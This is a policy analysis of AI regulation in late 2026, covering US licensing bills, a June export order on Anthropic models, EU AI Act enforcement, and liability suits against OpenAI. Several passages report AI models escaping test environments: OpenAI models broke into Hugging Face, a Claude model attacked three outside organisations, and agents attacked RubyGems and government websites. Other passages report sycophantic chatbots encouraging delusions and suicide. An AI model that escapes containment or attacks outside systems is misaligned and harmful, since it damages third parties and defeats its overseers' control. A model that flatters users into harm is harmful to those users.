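The most drastic bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This is the only one of these bills that puts the burden of proof on developers before they build. Its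 definition of banned AI is very broad because it includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and a prosecutor could argue that some models now on sale qualify. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on this bill, Kennedy's or Hawley's (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

| Bill | Duty before release | What the government could stop | Last reported position |
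|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Give the NSA access 21 days ahead | Nothing directly; daily fines for refusing access | Introduced in July |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Safety plan; give the board access 45 days ahead | Breaches of the board's standards | Cruz objected on 29 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Build a kill switch | Nothing; the developer holds the switch | Paul objected on 16 September |
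| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Maintain the ability to shut down | A deployed model, after catastrophic harm | Introduced in the House |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Comply with the testing programme | Deployment by a developer that doesn't comply | With the Commerce Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Wait for the new regulator | Development as well as release | Introduced in September |

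A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in enough to pay a $100,000 fine in about a minute and a $20 million fine in three and a half hours. The Secure AI Act sets a minimum fine, so the actual fine could be higher, but a large developer could treat the minimum as a fee for skipping the test.

Another proposal comes closer to a licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the same day that he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Any bill that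 hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### The export-control action of June 2026

In early June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites frontier developers to voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. It also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI and cybersecurity. BBB National Programs notes that the order offers no safe harbour, so companies that cooperate get no legal protection.

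Within days the government issued a binding order. On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make freely. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

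The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* identifies two provisions: the Act's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, on military-intelligence users abroad. The second provision fits the reason given in the letter, which Reuters obtained. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, summarises the Reuters report as saying that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic, however, said the government was worried about reported jailbreaks, which the company considered minor and common to other models.

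The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world. The government hadn't published the order or explained why it singled out one company. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review.

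American customers could still lawfully use both models, but an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Two weeks later, the department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but didn't explain the phrase. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

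So the US government can get a frontier model off the market in a day without a new law. But Anthropic had broken no published rule and had no published test to pass, and outsiders can't tell whether the models became safer during those 18 days or the company only agreed to cooperate more. Export controls are also a poor match for the risk. They aren't aimed at Americans who plan cyberattacks, and they generally exempt technology that is already public, so a developer that had published its weights might have escaped the order, even though published weights are the hardest to control.

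Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, summed up the complaint as "No law. No process. No oversight", in a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 18 June, House members wrote to Lutnick about what Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) describes as a significant new application of export powers. Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators complained in August about unpredictable oversight, opaque standards and the government's treatment of OpenAI's models.

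In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in clear procedures, but its request is right because an official who can act without giving reasons can also let a favoured company off without explanation.

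Other existing powers in the United States are narrower. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos. The commission acted because the company had allegedly misled its customers. It can use this power only against deception or some other breach of consumer law, and the process is slow. Unlike the EU's regulators, the state agencies that receive incident reports can't order a model off the market.

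### Delay, incumbents and expertise

The main objection to licensing is that people lose the benefits of a model while officials examine it. A small example came in June 2026, when organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their networks abruptly lost access to it. Cruz adds that Chinese developers won't wait for an American board.

A known waiting period costs a developer much less than a sudden ban, because the developer can plan for it and use the time to prepare servers and train sales staff. A review with no end is the greater danger. The law could set a deadline, but it must also specify what happens when officials miss it. If the model goes on sale automatically, the developer gains from a slow review, as drug companies could before 1962. If the model stays off the market, officials can block it by doing nothing. A fair compromise would be to allow officials one extension, with written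 reasons that a court can review.

If the United States required a licence to sell AI, Chinese companies selling there would need one too. The requirement wouldn't stop Americans from downloading weights published abroad, which no domestic licensing system can fully prevent.

Licensing could also protect dominant companies from smaller competitors. A $20 million application would take 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would spare most start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory with no customers could train a very capable model. It would be better to charge small companies lower fees without exempting dangerous capabilities.

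Large developers may also influence whoever grants the licences. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, and that the Treasury Secretary has discussed the idea with them. Such a body could hire good people quickly, but if it also decided who may enter the market, the established companies would help judge their future rivals. A public agency should therefore keep that decision.

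Critics are right that few regulators could evaluate a frontier model today. The bills therefore draw on agencies with relevant expertise, such as the NSA, which knows about cyberattacks, and the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Putting the burden of proof on the developer also makes the regulator's job easier, because officials only have to check the evidence. But if officials approve a weak test by mistake, their approval may falsely reassure people. Fees from applicants could pay for specialists, as they do at the FDA, although an agency that relies on fees may come to see applicants as its customers.

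### Harm before release

The hardest objection to approval before release is that a model can cause harm well before its release. MacKenzie recounts in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that some OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A board that received access 45 days before release might not yet have heard of such a model. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own research and never apply for a licence, and a thief can steal weights long before anyone plans to sell them.

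One reply is to require approval earlier. Drug companies need clearance before the first human trial, long before they sell anything, and a developer could similarly need permission before a very large training run and again before its staff use the result. California came close to this in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and shutdown capabilities before training, and would have banned using as well as releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, so officials deciding whether to permit training would have to judge the developer's security and containment instead, which they can inspect.

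Other proposals rely on information. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have published, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require developers to have confidential channels for reporting catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Under another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody came to harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Bill text that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published in July similarly defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment. All three proposals would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which the state laws' narrower definitions might miss.

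Officials who receive reports still need the power to act on them. The commentary on the FRONTIER Act criticizes it for letting the government see a great deal but intervene only after large events. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap, since Homeland Security could give its order only after a deployed model had caused catastrophic harm. To stop a model that had escaped from a test, the department would need authority over unreleased models and would have to use it before the damage became catastrophic.

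## How the EU enforces its rules on general-purpose models

The European Union already has a regulator with many of the powers the American bills would create. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models within the European Commission, can demand documents and test a model. The Commission can also fine the developer or have the model taken off the European market. These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. Their first serious test concerns models that did damage before their release, a problem most of the American bills don't solve either.

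### A year of duties without penalties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also address possible large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

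For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine providers that ignored these duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. It still prefers to start with these talks and uses its formal powers when talking isn't enough. This suits a small office because engineers can sometimes quickly resolve questions that lawyers would argue over for months. But the public can't see what the office asked for or what it accepted.

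The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as amended in July 2026:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement, including of the rules on general-purpose models |
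| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

### From a request for documents to a fine

Suppose a developer sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, and the AI Office suspects that the developer barely tested whether criminals could use the model to attack computer networks.

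The case would probably begin with a letter from the European Commission, which can use *Article 91* of the AI Act to request the documents the developer is required to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The letter must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Without those fines, a developer with embarrassing test records would have more reason to reply vaguely than honestly.

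If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators may get the source code, the model weights and the servers that run the model, with all the access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs of the evaluators' work, so that the developer can't learn the test questions and train the model to answer them. A developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine, whereas METR has similar access at Anthropic only by invitation.

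The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. In judging their independence, it considers any owners, managers or staff they share with a developer, and any contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but few people can evaluate a frontier model, and some of the best already work closely with developers. The Commission might hesitate, for example, to appoint METR in a case against Anthropic or OpenAI.

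Suppose the tests show that the model gives beginners serious help breaking into company networks. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are orders in practice, since the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't repeat this condition for a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for these harsher measures.

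The developer can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action. This turns a voluntary commitment into an enforceable control. The developer can no longer change it on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI changed theirs, and the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitment.

Evaluations take time, so the implementing regulation has an emergency procedure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. Unlike the American export order of June 2026, the procedure requires a breach of a published law. But Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures, and a developer might argue in court that an implementing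 regulation can't add them.

As a last step, the European Commission can fine the developer. Before doing so, it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must send it preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

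A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, far heavier than New York's $1 million penalty for a first violation.

The procedure sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, but the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the breach. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Frontier developers replace their models far more often than that, so a fine may come long after the developer has withdrawn the model.

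### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 1 August, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was already discussing cybersecurity with OpenAI and Anthropic.

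On 24 August the AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. He notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complicated than that title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55 to assess and reduce those risks.

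On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered three topics (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), which Virkkunen named in a speech in Dublin on 14 October as security, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

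In Dublin, Virkkunen didn't name any companies. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over the summer's incidents. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Under a purely voluntary scheme such as the White House accord, the matter could have ended there.

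Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October. If that is right, they were a second round after the general letters of August. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. If they had, an EU case would be easier to justify, since the Act is concerned with systemic risks "at Union level".

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. But a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc described the same position on 6 December. Formal proceedings would be the first step towards a fine, but opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

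### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces, excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before putting them on the market. Lawyers therefore argue that testing is outside the AI Office's authority. They have a strong case on a literal reading, because both incidents happened during tests. The exemption also makes sense, because a university group shouldn't have to write a risk assessment every time it trains an experimental model.

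Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Mentioning development would make little sense if the duty began only at release.

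The argument is strongest if the developer later sells the escaped model or a closely related one. The Commission could then say that the developer neglected a risk while developing a model that the Act covers. If the escaped model never reaches the market, it may never count as a general-purpose model. The Commission would then have to argue that the escape revealed poor risk management for the developer's other models, which is harder to prove.

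Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it does not fit an accidental attack on a real company well, even though the attack took place in the real world.

The dates may give the companies another defence. The incidents came to light in July, when the duties already applied, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August. A court might refuse to allow a penalty for conduct that ended before the penalty existed. The Commission could avoid this problem by concentrating on faults that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the developer hadn't corrected.

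If the lawyers are right that the exemption covers internal use, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months while the AI Office waited for a release that might never happen. Legislators could close this gap by ending the exemption when a test harms somebody outside the company or when the model passes a stated capability threshold, while keeping ordinary research exempt. Until legislators or the Court of Justice settle the point, the Commission's strongest powers are probably safest to use on models already on sale.

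### What the threat of a fine is worth

Even where the Act clearly applies, a developer may decide that breaking it would be profitable. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the Commission will catch and fine it, the expected cost is €60 million.

Now suppose that proper testing would delay a new model by two months, and that the model would bring in €150 million a month in extra sales, half of it profit. Skipping the tests would then add €150 million in profit, so a developer that thought only about money would skip them. To deter it with the maximum fine alone, the Commission would have to raise the chance of catching it to one in four. Alternatively, legislators could raise the maximum fine to €1.5 billion (7.5% of turnover).

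The fine would probably be below the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed. But a developer that breaks the law may also lose customers and face private lawsuits, which could cost it more than the fine.

A withdrawal changes the calculation more. Suppose the EU provides a quarter of the developer's sales, all its EU sales depend on the new model, and the Commission keeps the model off the EU market for six months. The developer loses €2.5 billion in sales and, at the same profit margin, €1.25 billion in profit.

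| What happens if the Commission catches the developer | Cost | Expected cost at a one in ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the maximum fine | €200 million | €20 million |
| The maximum fine | €600 million | €60 million |
| The maximum fine and a six-month withdrawal | €1.85 billion | €185 million |

Only the last of these costs the developer more than the €150 million it gains by skipping the tests. The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds whenever a developer earns much more from selling its model than the Commission can fine it.

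A recall power has two other advantages. It can stop the harm, whereas a developer can pay a fine and keep selling the model. It also works against a company with little revenue. A laboratory with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which it could easily pay if investors had given it €2 billion. Losing access to the European market would be much harder to explain to those investors.

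But the threat of withdrawal works only if developers believe it. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt the businesses and hospitals that use it, so both they and the developer would put pressure on the Commission. If the developer still expects a one in ten chance of a fine but only a one in fifty chance of withdrawal, the combined expected cost falls to €85 million, and skipping the tests again costs less than running them. A recall also achieves little once people have downloaded the weights.

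The Commission could make its threats credible by starting with smaller restrictions. For example, it could keep a model available for ordinary work but have the developer switch off the model's ability to act on outside networks until new tests were complete.

### A small office with a growing job

Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). These 40 people have to read developers' replies, evaluate models and help prepare cases against companies with far more engineers and lawyers. The one in ten chance in the example may therefore be too high for breaches that nobody reports.

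The office can get help from the Scientific Panel and outside experts. It has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. A tip from an employee saves the office much of the work of finding a problem itself.

According to the preamble to the Act's July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A developer's own chatbot is a typical example. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

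The office has powers over these systems like those of a national product regulator, including on-site inspections. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention inspections for models. Officials might therefore be able to visit a developer's premises when investigating a chatbot, but would have to request access when investigating the model behind it.

The preamble calls on the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This is encouraging, but it leaves the decision to the normal budget process.

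National authorities are behind schedule too. Member states were supposed to name them by August 2025, and the amendments cite their late establishment as one reason for postponing part of the Act. In its July 2026 announcement, the European Commission still stressed that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating and funding them properly. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so the delay shouldn't hold up a case against OpenAI or Anthropic over their models. It matters more for someone who has been unlawfully manipulated by another company's AI system and lives in a country with no authority ready to investigate.

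### The postponed duties

The amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models but postponed those for high-risk systems. They extended the August 2026 deadline for Annex III systems by 16 months and the deadline for AI in regulated products by a year.

According to the preamble, the postponement was needed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs significantly. A small company that makes recruitment software, for example, might have paid consultants to guess what the law required, then paid again when the standards came out and the guess turned out to be wrong. It might also have had no authority to ask.

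The amendments also stem from the Commission's broader aim of making European companies more competitive by cutting unnecessary regulation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The service cites the Draghi report, a study of the European economy, which warned that excessive regulation can put EU companies at a disadvantage.

*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Virkkunen herself opposed a delay and wanted the standards and authorities ready in time for the original deadlines. She had warned that delays could undermine legal certainty. Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for work that their slower competitors could put off, and they may be less willing to prepare early next time.

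The delay also harms the people these systems affect. A rejected job applicant must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against faulty software, including human oversight. Some applicants will wait much longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Each month of delay lets more products qualify for this exemption. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027, for example, could stay on sale to private employers for years without complying.

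Some older public systems have a long transition too. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule for AI components of the EU's large databases, such as those on visas and asylum. Components in use before August 2027 don't have to comply until the end of 2030.

A short delay was reasonable for duties that depend on standards, such as proving that a system is accurate enough. But the amendments also postponed deployers' duties. An employer doesn't need a European standard to keep its recruitment software's logs for six months or to assign a trained person to check the software's decisions. Legislators could have let those duties begin on time, and the new authorities would then have had logs to inspect when they opened.

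## Liability and insurance

Someone injured by an AI product can sue without waiting for a regulator to act or for the postponed parts of the AI Act to begin. If they win, the company pays damages, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. Nobody has to approve the product before release, and the company chooses its own precautions.

### What a claimant must prove

There are three main grounds for such a claim.

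| Ground | What the claimant must prove | Does it help the company to have been careful? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the claimant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused the harm | Yes |
| Strict liability | The company carried on an unusually dangerous activity, which caused the harm | No |
| Product liability | The company supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the harm | Usually not |

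Suppose an app uses AI to calculate insulin doses, and a wrong dose puts a patient in hospital. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the developer did something careless, such as skipping a test that reasonable developers run. The industry's voluntary standards may help show what those tests are. In a product liability claim, the patient can argue that the app was unsafe even if the developer was careful. In practice the two claims overlap, because American courts often ask whether the developer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost.

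Strict liability for dangerous activities mainly covers work such as blasting, which stays dangerous even when done carefully. Some legal scholars want courts to treat training frontier models the same way, but this is not established law.

### How much care is enough

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost (or burden) of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the loss.

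Suppose an AI developer tests its models on computers connected to the internet. There is a 2% chance each year that a model escapes and does $400 million of damage, so the expected loss is $8 million a year. Isolating the test computers would cost $3 million a year. A developer that doesn't isolate them is negligent under the Hand formula, because isolation costs less than the expected loss.

The formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If isolation only halves the risk, it prevents an expected $4 million of damage, so it is worth $3 million but not $5 million. A court needs all these figures to apply the formula properly, and for a new technology it may have to guess most of them. The court needs less information under strict liability, because the developer pays for the damage whether or not it was careful. The developer therefore has to do the calculation itself, using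 information that a judge doesn't have.

Both rules work badly if the loss exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so the developer should buy a $20 million safeguard that removes the risk. But it can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected cost is only $1 million. If it considers only its own finances, it will skip the safeguard. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the damage it causes "judgment-proof".

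The largest developers are worth far more than $1 billion, but much of their value comes from expected future sales. That value could disappear after a catastrophe, when victims would need compensation.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 1985 rules on defective products left it unclear whether software counts as a product. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

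The patient in the insulin example would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to establish. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. The court must presume that the app was defective if:

- the developer doesn't disclose that evidence;
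- the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the injury came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

Test records may not explain the model's answer. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

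Under the second ground, a breach of the AI Act's safety duties can help an injured person in court. The delay to the high-risk duties therefore weakens private claims too, since a developer can't breach a duty that doesn't yet apply.

Developers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. AI companies may rely on it often, because they regularly find abilities and faults in their models that they didn't predict. But they remain responsible for defects caused by later updates, or by a lack of security updates, while the software is under their control.

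The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Discrimination and purely financial losses are not enough for a claim, so a job applicant rejected by biased software cannot claim compensation under it.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped that applicant. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The applicant now has to rely on discrimination law and on national fault rules, which differ from country to country.

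### State lawsuits against OpenAI

The United States has no federal equivalent of the new directive, so its courts are testing how older laws apply to AI. State attorneys general mostly use consumer protection law, which usually lets a state act against a misleading claim without proving that the claim injured a particular person.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas also sued in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

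The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide. The states also object to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" and to its unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. If a court agrees that such statements misled customers, a company could owe large sums for breaking a promise that no authority could have forced it to keep.

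The lawsuits also cover conduct before a model is released. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Such claims could fill part of the gap left by laws that apply only to models on the market.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", and that it wants industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The growing number of lawsuits may have encouraged this, but so could public pressure and new state laws.

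The states used a similar strategy against Meta over children's safety, but reports of the result differ widely. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, mentions an $18 billion settlement, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* says the approach won $942 million. Even the lower figure is over 300 times the largest penalty for a single violation of New York's RAISE Act.

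### Florida's request to stop new models

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety. As evidence, Uthmeier cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites.

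The motion argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. But a company can support a rule for every developer and oppose an order that stops only that company without contradicting itself.

Granting the request would in effect impose a licensing condition on one company. A judge would have to decide which guardrails were good enough and who counted as independent, without the technical staff or published standards that a licensing agency would have. OpenAI could also question whether a Florida court should control research in California. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

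In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, rejecting the company's argument that it belonged in federal court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model and show legislators what they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

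### Private suits and the companies' defences

People who sue over chatbot harm to themselves or their relatives must prove more than the states do, including causation. In November 2025 six adults and one teenager, or their families, sued OpenAI in California. According to Fortune (2025), they claimed the company had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four of the seven had died by suicide. In February 2026 a California judge placed a dozen cases under joint management. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that there were about two dozen cases by July and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

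Other claims involve people who never used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, says that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). A regulator's test of how ChatGPT treats its users might easily miss harm to someone like her.

OpenAI's defences are clearest in the suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company told a federal court that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another filing, a victim's widow disputed OpenAI's claim that the First Amendment's protection of free speech shields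 it.

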